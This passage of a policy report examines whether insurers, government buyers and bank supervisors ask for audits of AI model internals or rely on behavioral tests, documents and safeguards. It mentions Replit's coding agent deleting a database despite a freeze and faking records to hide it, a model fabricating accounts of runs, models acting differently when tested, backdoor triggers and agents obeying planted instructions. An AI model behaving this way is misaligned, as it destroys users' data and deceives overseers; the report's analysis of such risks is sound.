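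The association lists "mandatory model audits" among the conditions that insurers might impose, alongside third-party certification, reporting duties and restrictions on use. The phrase could mean anything from a review of test results to a study of activations. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, argues in the same report that people can validate an application of generative AI by its predictive benefits, even though they do not understand the technology's inner workings. The association says the skills and tools for even this kind of validation are lacking. An insurer that cannot yet judge a model by its outputs will probably spend money on learning to do so before it spends any on studying the model's internals.

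In the association's survey of 600 business customers in six countries, over 90% said they would value insurance for generative AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association calls this willingness surprisingly high and advises caution. Even taken at face value, these answers show demand for compensation after a loss, and clients whose claims are paid promptly may not care how the insurer assessed the model.

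### Munich Re's aiSure

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018, when it covered a model for detecting fraud. Under its aiSure policies, the insurer and the client can agree on a measure, such as an error rate, and a threshold. If the model does worse than the threshold, the policy pays. Some versions cover the client's own losses without requiring a legal claim.

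Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the assessment in two steps. Underwriters first review how the client develops and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data, changes in the data over time, or poor monitoring. In this step they also analyze the model's inputs and outputs. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to fall short. The premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance.

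Suppose a vendor guarantees that its fraud detector will miss no more than 2% of 10,000 frauds a year, and the insurer pays $500 for each miss above 200. Past data suggest that the model usually misses 1.5%, in which case the insurer pays nothing. But in one year out of ten, criminals change their methods and the model misses 4%. The insurer then pays $100,000 for the 200 extra misses, so the expected claim is $10,000 a year. Even an internals audit that predicted every bad year could save the insurer no more than that on this policy. Such an audit would also have trouble predicting the bad years, because the model stays the same when the criminals change their methods.

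Because the calculation depends on performance, Munich Re can apply it to any type of model. The company calls aiSure "model-agnostic" and offers cover against discrimination suits to clients that use "black-box AI" to screen job applicants. Besides outputs, Munich Re reviews the data and procedures used to develop a model, but an underwriter can check whether the training data represent the client's customers without examining the weights.

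This approach suits a fraud detector with years of labeled transactions. It suits the bank's coding agent less well, because the agent's worst failure may not have happened yet and it may behave better when a task looks like a test. Evidence from internals could in principle be more useful for the coding agent. But it is harder to agree on a threshold for an agent that does many kinds of work, and Munich Re's published method for generative AI still begins with the development process and past performance.

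Munich Re also contributes to AI research, which makes it a useful case for judging whether insurers will support interpretability. The two papers it highlights are about uncertainty quantification, the study of how far to trust a model's predictions. They deal with estimating the risk of error in models that sort cases into classes or predict numbers. Such estimates are useful to an insurer that pays according to error rates, and making them doesn't require explaining the model's internal computation.

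### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, the insurance start-up where Trout works. The company also writes policies of up to $50 million, and CSIS names ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, as an AIUC policyholder. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says AIUC-1 assesses how an agent "behaves autonomously" in a range of real-world conditions as well as what its makers designed it to do.

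CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* sets out requirements on data, security and accountability, and Open Cybersecurity describes several of the security requirements in more detail. They call for several kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Example of a requirement | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | At least every three months, outside experts check whether the agent's tool calls exceed its permissions | The agent's actions |
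| Safeguards | The company limits the agent's access to data that its task requires | Software and settings around the model |
| Documents | A failure plan names who is responsible after a security breach or seriously harmful output | Plans and policies |
| Monitoring | The company watches for attempts to manipulate the agent through its inputs | Logs and alerts |
| Model integrity | The company verifies the integrity of the model it deploys | The model's files |

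The integrity check comes closest to an internals audit because the files it covers contain the model's weights. It usually compares a digital fingerprint of the files with that of the approved version. A match means that nobody has altered the weights, but the check doesn't test how they will make the agent behave. An assessor could check every requirement in the table without interpreting the model's activations.

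AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so it could add evidence about model internals later. According to *AIUC-1*, an online guide, the first revision of 2026 changed 26 requirements and began to label evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. The second focused on agents' permissions, their connections to outside tools, and third-party risks. These priorities make sense for an insurer, because a coding agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, regardless of its internal activations.

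Certification also depends on firms with particular skills. BSI, the British standards body, assesses a company's policies and operational controls, while adversarial testing covers the agent's behavior. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification in October 2026 for the business risks of AI systems and agents. Accountants are well placed to check whether a company ran its quarterly tests and kept its logs, but most would have to hire someone else to study a model's circuits.

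AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard and sells insurance to companies that want to show they are safe. It might keep the requirements easy so that more clients qualify, or overstate the need for its certificate. Trout and colleagues, four of whom work for AIUC, answer that ordinary assurance firms have less incentive to judge risks accurately, because they have no financial stake to match the risks they assess, whereas insurers pay when their judgments are wrong. Insurers also have to keep compliance affordable for their customers, which discourages them from adding pointless requirements.

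The answer is reasonable for insured losses. It is stronger if AIUC pays a substantial share of the claims itself, and weaker if other insurers supply the capital and AIUC earns most of its income from selling policies. Either way, AIUC's incentive doesn't extend to losses above the policy limit.

Competition for clients also makes a strict requirement for audits of model internals unlikely. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so most applicants could meet one only with a developer's help.

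### Questions from other specialists

Other specialist insurers mostly publish what they cover rather than how they choose clients. Beazley is a partial exception, as CSIS says Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, which resembles how cyber insurers began. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it sells and manages policies for other insurers, currently two Lloyd's syndicates. It covers underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations up to $25 million.

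*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares insurers' public materials and finds that they emphasize different losses. Munich Re concentrates on performance and drift, Armilla on hallucinations and wider liability, and CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln on intellectual property and technology errors. Insurers need different evidence to underwrite each kind of loss. An insurer covering copyright claims, for example, needs to know what the client publishes and whether anyone checks it first.

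Testudo began selling AI insurance in January 2026 to medium and large businesses that use generative AI. A lawsuit triggers its policy. In the litigation data Testudo compiles, cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The underwriter of such a policy needs to estimate how often businesses like the client get sued and how much the cases cost. Two clients with identical models may have very different risks if one uses its model to write advertisements and the other to give medical advice.

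Internals audits could fit more naturally with AXA XL's cover. In 2024 it introduced an addition to its cyber policies that covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. CSIS says the cover is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT. These clients may be able to let an examiner see the weights, and poisoned data can leave a model with hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss. But the advantages CSIS sees in these clients are that an underwriter can verify their governance, where their training data came from and how they validate their models. An insurer would probably want those checks first, since it is easier to prevent data poisoning than to find its effects in a finished model.

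### A blueprint for underwriting AI agents

Trout and colleagues offer a blueprint for what AI insurers should build by 2030. The co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Casper, whose earlier paper argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They may not all endorse every claim, but their backgrounds make the blueprint a fair guide to what informed people in the industry are considering.

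Like Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for past claims to predict future ones reliably, since the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They propose using performance evaluations instead, which they compare to penetration testing, where a company pays experts to attack its computer systems. An underwriter would also ask about safeguards and governance, commission red-teaming and, where it applies, deliberately disrupt the system to see how it responds. Test scores would serve as "quasi-actuarial data", which the insurer would combine with records of how much the client uses the agent to estimate expected losses. It would then adjust the price for the system's design, its safeguards and the client's sector, and add a charge for the risk of many clients failing at once. The table of recommended actions for insurers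 doesn't include examining weights or activations.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now, because a defect in a shared model could affect thousands of clients at once. This exclusion would make internals audits less valuable to insurers, since they would no longer cover the losses that an audit of the underlying model might help prevent. If the bank's policy had this exclusion, the insurer would need to assess how the bank had configured and supervised its agent, but the bank would bear the risk of a defect in the model itself.

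Enforcing this exclusion could create some demand for technical investigation. After a loss, the insurer would want to blame the developer's model and the bank would want to blame its own configuration. If the agent deleted files after misreading an ambiguous instruction, who pays could depend on whether the model failed or the instruction was careless, and the model's activations might be relevant. Trout and colleagues say such exclusions are unenforceable without suitable logs, and they recommend structured forensic reports after major claims. An investigator could also give the same instruction to other models to see whether they made the same mistake, which would be cheaper than tracing a circuit and easier to explain to an arbitrator.

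### The losses so far

Insurers would have more reason to buy evidence from model internals if it predicted the losses they already pay for, but they have trouble counting those losses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says this is because insurers record AI losses under cyber, product liability and other labels, and most are not equipped to track AI's part in them. AI losses may also still be rare.

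Public records give a rough picture of AI losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfakes and copyright suits are prominent. Businesses that merely use AI barely appear. An internals audit would have predicted few of the deepfake cases, because the model was usually working properly and gave the person making the fraudulent video what they asked for. Copyright suits often depend on what the developer put into the training data or what the model produced, and the direct evidence is the developer's records for the first and output tests for the second.

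*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with opinions from American federal courts. In the database, 261 incidents (26.4%) fall under AI system safety, failures and limitations, the most obvious place to look for defects that an internals audit could find. If audits had given useful warning of half of these, a generous assumption given how auditors have performed in experiments, they would have warned of about 13% of all incidents. Behavioral tests would also have revealed some of those. Another 14.9% of incidents involve discrimination or unequal performance between groups, which an auditor can usually measure from outputs.

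Intellectual property accounts for 28.8% of the court opinions, but its closest counterpart in the incident database accounts for only 0.2% of incidents. A liability insurer pays for lawsuits and settlements, so it would give copyright far more weight than the incident data suggest. That makes audits of model internals look even less useful. But court opinions omit cases that settle early and a company's own losses, such as a deleted database.

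The five cases below help show where an internals audit might have made a difference. CSIS describes the first three, and Trout and colleagues describe the other two.

| Case | Immediate cause | Most direct way to find the risk beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | A false answer to a customer | Ask the chatbot about refunds |
| The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud | Criminals impersonated its executives | Test how staff verify payment requests |
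| Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement | The company's use of copyrighted works | Review its records of training data |
| Replit's coding agent deleted a database after an instruction to freeze all changes | The agent disobeyed, and had the power to delete | Test it under a freeze and review its permissions |
| An AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform | A security flaw in the platform | Pay experts to attack the platform |

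Replit's agent is the best candidate. It also faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. A probe for deception might have detected that, but only after the database was gone. To prevent the deletion, an auditor would have had to find in advance that the agent was liable to ignore a freeze, and Replit would have had to act on the finding. Restricting the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss whether the agent was deceptive, confused or careless.

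Losses of this kind are likely to become more common as companies give agents more authority. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes another coding agent that deleted production databases, at PocketOS Software in April 2026. The record of past losses may therefore understate the future value of internals audits. Five well-known cases are also a poor sample of the losses insurers pay for, and the easiest way to prevent an accident is much clearer after it happens than before.

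Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that underwriters of lawyers' malpractice insurance see rising losses as the profession adopts AI. If a lawyer files a brief with an invented precedent, for example, the insurer needs to know whether the firm checks its citations. Knowing this helps it predict the next claim more than knowing which features were active when the model invented the case.

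### If internals evidence were cheap

Published forms and standards reflect what insurers can get today at a tolerable price. They don't mention activations. Underwriters may have considered such evidence and rejected it, or nobody may have offered it to them in a usable form. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC approves of the board's attention to explainability, performance degradation and dependence on third parties. This is only weak evidence of interest in internals, since post-hoc explanations might be enough to address explainability.

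Insurers are more openly frustrated about access to the models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models because some releases, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are restricted and the best models all score near the maximum on public benchmarks. Insurers therefore have to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Harder tests and permission to run them would resolve much of this complaint. An insurer with that access might then ask for activations as well, but it would first want to know what the model can do.

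Evidence about model internals could also reach insurers without a separate audit. Trout and colleagues expect underwriting to begin with frequent, labor-intensive tests and later to rely on data that cloud companies and model developers supply automatically. A developer that already ran probes on its models' activations could add the number of alarms to this data with little extra work. After a few years, the insurer could check whether clients whose agents set off more alarms also made more claims. If they did, premiums might come to depend on activations without any underwriter having asked for them. However, the developer would choose and run the probes, so the insurer would still need a way to verify what the developer reported.

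## What public and private buyers ask for

A buyer can make evidence a condition of the sale, which most insurers can't do because they have no contract with the developer. Governments also publish many of their terms, so outsiders can see what they ask vendors to provide. The American terms matter most because of how much the government buys. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls it the world's largest purchaser of goods and services and says its conditions can affect how companies develop their products.

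### The White House rules on unbiased AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for any large language model a federal agency buys. The model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and it must be politically neutral. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, explained how to write the principles into contracts. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), mentions model weights once, as an example of information that agencies should avoid, "where practicable", requiring vendors to disclose.

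That wording leaves room for exceptions. It also covers only what the vendor must disclose, so an agency could still ask for a report from an outside auditor who had examined the weights on the developer's premises, though OMB doesn't suggest that either.

Agencies must request four things whenever they invite bids for a language model: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. A large developer probably has most of these already. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about training that affects accuracy, system prompts, content filters and any changes made by a reseller. It can also request benchmark scores and the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

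The bias tests are behavioral. OMB's example is paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for short biographies of a Republican and a Democratic senator with similar careers, then score both answers for tone and factual errors. If the same difference appears across hundreds of pairs, the model is slanted, whatever the cause.

One part of the neutrality principle forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so the cause of a slant in a model's outputs matters. A slant could come from a deliberate instruction or from the mix of text the model learned from. An auditor might look for the difference in the model's activations, but a developer's intentions are easier to find in its training records and system prompts, and the memorandum lets agencies ask about both.

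Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a problem for behavioral evidence too, because the vendor can choose the test questions. An agency worried about this would probably want to run its own tests before asking for the model's activations.

OMB also recognizes that agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software. In those cases, what an agency can learn depends on how much the developer will cooperate. Insurers of deployers face the same difficulty. The government does have a strong sanction against the vendor. Agencies should make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

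Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the memorandum leaves out internals. Some agencies develop their own language models and could study the weights without anyone's permission. For these models, OMB expects documents on how the agency trained and evaluated the model, what controls it has and how the development team handles feedback, but not any analysis of weights or activations. The memorandum is about political bias and truthfulness, though, which buyers can judge fairly well from outputs. A memorandum about deceptive agents might have asked for different evidence. The OMB memorandum also doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages the agencies that run them to follow it.

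### The government's standard AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI purchases, and the successive drafts show which demands it kept after negotiating with industry.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It required any system that reasoned in steps, searched for documents or acted as an agent to summarize the steps between input and output. The system also had to give a reason whenever it passed a request to a particular model, and link to the sources behind its answer.

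If the bank's coding agent worked for a federal agency, an official could use such a record to see that the agent had read a file, searched the web and then edited a program, which would be useful after an accident. But ordinary software can log those actions, and a model's summary of its own reasoning is another output of the model. When Claude described runs of the browser game that had never taken place, a log of tool use would have exposed the fabrication, while a summary written by the model might have repeated it.

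The draft also let the government ask for documentation of a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". This could have included a study of the model's circuits, if the developer had one. But GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a developer without such a study would not have had to commission one.

Its demand for behavioral tests was stronger. The government could run its own benchmarks at any time, on the system as federal employees used it, and the contractor had to supply the tools to automate this. The government could also keep the questions and methods secret. The vendor therefore could not prepare its model for the questions or submit a different version from the one it delivered, as it could when running its own tests. A model could still recognize that a question was a test.

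Industry objected to several parts of the draft, and GSA revised it in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a new sentence exempting contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. The law firm reads this as a response to companies' worries about the disclosure duties. The first draft had not asked for weights by name, so companies were apparently worried that its documentation terms could be read broadly enough to include them.

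The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government kept the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the outputs less truthful. The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" on truthfulness. Will mentions no right to examine weights or activations.

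In principle, "other factors" could include a model's tendency to deceive. But an automated assessment of a deployed system sends it inputs and scores the outputs, so the government would have to negotiate a different kind of access to test for deception with a probe. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor's duty to provide documentation and "technical capability" applies when compliance depends on how the customer configures the model.

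According to Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools that handle government data if a language model is a material feature of the product. If the clause had required audits of model internals, it would have created a large market for them at once, but it would also have applied to small contractors who resell a model and have no access to its weights. A requirement limited to a few dangerous uses, or to developers, would be easier to defend.

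### European model clauses

The European Commission offers voluntary clauses that public bodies can attach to AI contracts, and revised them in *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* (2025). The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems.

The full version largely turns the Act's requirements into promises by the supplier about risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The buyer also gets a right to audit, which could in principle extend to a model's internals if the parties agreed.

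The European clauses require more than the American ones when a system affects a particular person. Under the 2023 edition, a supplier had to help the public body explain an individual decision by identifying the key factors behind it and the input changes that would have led to a different result. Suppose a city's system refuses someone a housing benefit. The supplier could change the applicant's recorded income, household size and address one at a time, and report which changes reversed the refusal. This post-hoc explanation answers a question the applicant is likely to have, and the supplier can produce it just by querying the model.

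The demands of these public buyers fall into four groups:

| Buyer's terms | Documents | Behavioral tests | Explanations | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Use policy, model card and user guides, with training details on request | Vendor's bias tests and benchmark scores, on request | Features that make the model cite sources, on request | Agencies should avoid compelling disclosure of weights |
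| GSA clause, first draft | Existing documentation, known biases and test methods | Government's own benchmarks on the deployed system | Summaries of steps, reasons for choosing a model, sources | No specific demand |
| EU clauses for high-risk systems | Technical documentation, logs and risk management | Evidence of accuracy and robustness | Help in explaining individual decisions | A general right of audit, with no specific demand |

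Written terms are an incomplete guide to what governments want, since officials can negotiate extra access in private and intelligence agencies have reason to keep their requirements secret. But the terms are good evidence of what an ordinary vendor has to prepare, which is what would support a regular market for audits.

### Certificates and questionnaires in private purchasing

Private companies rarely publish their contracts, so the evidence about them is less direct. Many ask vendors for certificates. An outside body can certify that an organization meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organizations should manage AI. The standard requires policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, controls on suppliers, and regular internal reviews.

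The standard's "internal" reviews examine the organization, not a model's activations. An assessor may ask whether the company tests its models before release, who approves the results and what happens after a failure. A company that follows a sensible process can keep its certificate even if the process misses a hidden flaw. The certificate is still useful to a bank that wants to know whether a small vendor will notice and fix problems. AIUC-1, which vendors also use as a sales credential, comes closer to examining the model because it requires adversarial tests of the agent's behavior.

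Buyers also send questionnaires about data storage, security, subcontractors and whether the vendor trains its models on customers' data. As cyber insurers discovered, an honest "yes" on a questionnaire can conceal a poor safeguard. A question such as "Can you explain your model's decisions?" is worse, because a vendor could answer yes based on SHAP scores, a model's written reasoning, or research on circuits in an older model.

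Surveys give some idea of what buyers worry about. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,363 people for *The state of AI in early 2024*. Forty percent of respondents saw explainability as a risk of generative AI, but only 17% were working to reduce it. The gap might mean that companies lacked suitable tools, or that respondents readily named explainability as a risk but didn't think it important enough to pay for. The survey was also done before most companies had given agents much authority.

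The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked about purchasing more directly in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. It found that companies increasingly chose models as they would other software, weighing security and cost as well as performance. They used public benchmarks to narrow the field and then relied on their own tests. The sample is small and the firm invests heavily in AI companies, but it had no obvious reason to understate buyers' interest in internals. Neither survey included a question about what a company would pay for an internals audit after seeing good behavioral results, so they don't establish how much demand there is.

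The GSA clause may influence private contracts too. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies copy the clause's combination of notice before a model changes, early access to the replacement and tests run by the buyer. A private company can't assume it has the government's bargaining power, so Zava would prioritize rights the buyer can actually use.

In GSA's first draft, contractors had to make a reasonable effort to provide 30 days of access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. A bank with such a window could give the new coding agent copies of old tasks and compare its work with what the previous version did. If the agent makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of tasks and the bank runs *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is

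1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks on average, the bank has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 3,000 tests. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 0.3%. The bank could run more tests or focus on unusual tasks, but these figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the agent recognizes copied tasks as tests, running more of them may not help.

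An internals audit could fill this kind of gap. An auditor would have time to run existing probes in the 15-day window if they still worked on the new version, but developing and checking new ones in that time would be much harder. A buyer that receives several versions a year needs a method that carries over from one to the next, or it will pay for research repeatedly.

### Banks and their supervisors

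Banks should be the buyers most interested in how models work. A bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail, and supervisors expect it to understand the models it relies on.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set the precedent in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They told banks to have models checked by people who had not built them. These reviewers were to assess whether a model's design, data and assumptions made sense ("conceptual soundness"), monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

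When the guidance came out, checking the conceptual soundness of a bank's model often included examining its internals. A simple credit model might have a dozen weights, one for each fact about the borrower. A validator who saw that missed payments *lowered* the predicted risk of default would know that something was wrong, even if the model had performed well on last year's loans. Banks paid for this work because each weight had an obvious meaning.

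Neither is true of a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. The guidance already covered models that a bank could not examine fully because the vendor withheld its code. The bank could then rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the outputs) and on comparisons with other models. It also had to ask the vendor for evidence of how the product was developed and tested. A bank's validators therefore have a familiar alternative to examining internals when a developer refuses access.

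In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The bank must still manage its coding agent's risks under its general duties, but the rules that come closest to requiring it to understand a model don't cover the agent. Those rules remain relevant to conventional credit and fraud models, the models for which behavioral audits work best.

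In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine how supervisors could treat more complex models. They observe that many existing rules only imply that a bank must be able to explain its models, a standard that large AI models may be unable to meet. They are also skeptical of post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME, which can be inaccurate or unstable and can give a misleading impression of how a model works.

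The institute's paper mainly suggests adapting the rules rather than asking banks for mechanistic evidence. A supervisor might accept a less explainable model if it performs better, provided the bank monitors it closely, keeps people in charge and limits the damage it can do. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use to certain kinds of lending or set a floor on the capital required. For example, if a model calculated that a group of loans needed $60 million of capital and the floor was $70 million, the bank would have to hold $70 million even if nobody could find a fault in the model.

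A floor limits the damage from a model's errors, much as a policy limit caps an insurer's losses, so a supervisor gains less from finding out why the model might be wrong. The same is true for a bank that can restrict an agent's permissions.

Neither the American guidance nor the Basel paper requires an internals audit of a language model. But the older guidance did require validators to judge whether a model made sense as well as whether it worked, which took more than post-hoc explanation and outcome testing. If interpretability researchers could make an unsound circuit as clear to a validator as a wrong sign in a credit model, banks would have the staff and habits to use the finding, so they would be more likely customers for such a method than most companies.

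### Models that buyers can inspect without permission

Developers' secrecy might explain much of the lack of demand for audits of model internals. Models with downloadable weights provide a way to test this explanation, because a buyer needs only the files, enough computing power and someone with the right skills to examine one.

There is also a political reason to examine models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk that could take years to reverse. They want the government to keep the models out of federal contract work and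 sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

One fear about such models is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound programs for most customers but insert a security flaw when its input names a defense contractor. The bank's 3,000 tests would miss the flaw if none of them contained the trigger. A careful search of the weights might find the backdoor, so backdoors are one of the best cases for an internals audit.

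The remedies in the chairs' report don't require anyone to search a model's weights. An official enforcing a ban only needs to know where a model came from. A ban is also cheaper and more certain than an audit that might miss a backdoor, but it excludes safe models and does nothing about backdoors in American ones. Buyers with good alternatives will often prefer a ban.

GSA had considered a similar danger. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, it asked the public whether the draft dealt with foreign control of models where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". The draft would have contractors use models developed and run by American companies as much as possible. The first version had prohibited foreign AI systems altogether. Both versions relied on ownership and control to protect against covert changes, rather than on examining the model itself.

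The final clause is more lenient toward fully open models, which it defines as those whose architecture, weights, code and data are all available for public inspection. According to Will, contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the suppliers of these models, but there is no equivalent exception for models that publish only their weights, as most popular "open" models do. GSA may have had several reasons for the distinction, but it fits the view that weights are hard to assess without the data and code that produced them. The auditing game in which the successful teams had both the weights and the training data supports that view.

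*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI under these rules. Nvidia's head of external affairs argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said the duties that the draft would pass down to open-weight developers were unworkable. A contractor can download an open-weight model without dealing with the company that trained it, so it may have nobody to ask for documents or promises. Examining the weights could then replace evidence that a vendor would normally supply.

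OMB's contract requirements don't apply to models under a free, open-source license, which agencies can use without a vendor. OMB says agencies should still establish procedures for checking whether such a model follows the two principles before they use it, but lets them choose the procedures. An agency could meet this expectation by testing the model with a few hundred paired prompts.

There is little public evidence of buyers who go further. The American government's own examination of Chinese open-weight models used behavioral tests. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents running on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This is a serious weakness, and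 the testers could find it by planting instructions and watching what the agents did, but the same method could miss a trigger known only to its creator.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes Microsoft's method for that harder problem, a scanner that needs the model's files. The scanner tries to recover fragments of poisoned training data that the model has memorized. It also identifies likely triggers from unusual patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. The work shows that a company with a commercial interest in other developers' models will invest in this kind of inspection. However, Microsoft tested the method on models much smaller than the best open-weight ones, and a scanner that finds known types of backdoor can't certify that a model has none.

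Free access to weights hasn't led buyers to routinely commission audits of model internals. Many lack the staff, and a company that picked a model because it was cheap may not want to spend the savings on an inspection. Like competing insurers, buyers also have an incentive to wait for someone else to pay, since everyone who used a public model would soon learn of a backdoor found in it. An automated scanner could change this more than a new legal right of access would, because a hosting company could run it once on each model and include the cost in its price.

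### Writing assurance levels into contracts

A buyer who did want an internals audit would have trouble specifying it in a contract, because "examine the model's activations" could mean an afternoon with one probe or a year of research. Brundage and colleagues partly address this with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can mostly report on the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels they take less on trust and examine more of the organization. The levels differ in purpose and feasibility:

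| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice in outside assessment | Recommended now for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of company-wide risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions | Not yet technically or organizationally feasible |
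| 4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet technically or organizationally feasible |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff to increase with the audit's scope and level of assurance. A contract that asked only for "level 1" would not guarantee that anyone had studied the model's activations. The case for full access is strongest at level 4, because an auditor who cannot run the weights independently has to trust the developer to provide the right model. Even at level 4, running the model independently would be enough unless the auditor also had to explain what the model was doing.

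Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, and the levels could make this easier. A ministry could ask for a level 1 audit of the model behind an office assistant and a level 2 audit of one that helps doctors choose treatments, without drawing up a list of tests for each. It would still have to say which risks mattered, since a hospital could be highly confident about a model's information security and still know little about its risk of giving false medical advice.

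This is compatible with OMB's advice against demanding weights. The auditor could examine sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues propose, and the agency would receive only the conclusions. Developers would object less to this than to handing over files. Agencies would not need interpretability experts of their own, but they would need some way to judge the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation program and a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

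If an agency demanded level 3 or 4 today, nobody could supply it. The agency could keep the requirement and get no bids, or waive it and show vendors that it was not serious. Demand for these levels would have to begin with research contracts or pilots. Brundage and colleagues look to philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to pay for that research, but do not include ordinary customers.

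## Court rulings on explaining and inspecting automated decisions

Buyers can negotiate for evidence before they sign a contract, but a person turned down by an automated system can usually only complain or sue. A judge or regulator then decides what counts as an adequate explanation. Most rulings so far concern credit scores, risk ratings and DNA software, which are much simpler than a large language model.

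### A refused phone contract

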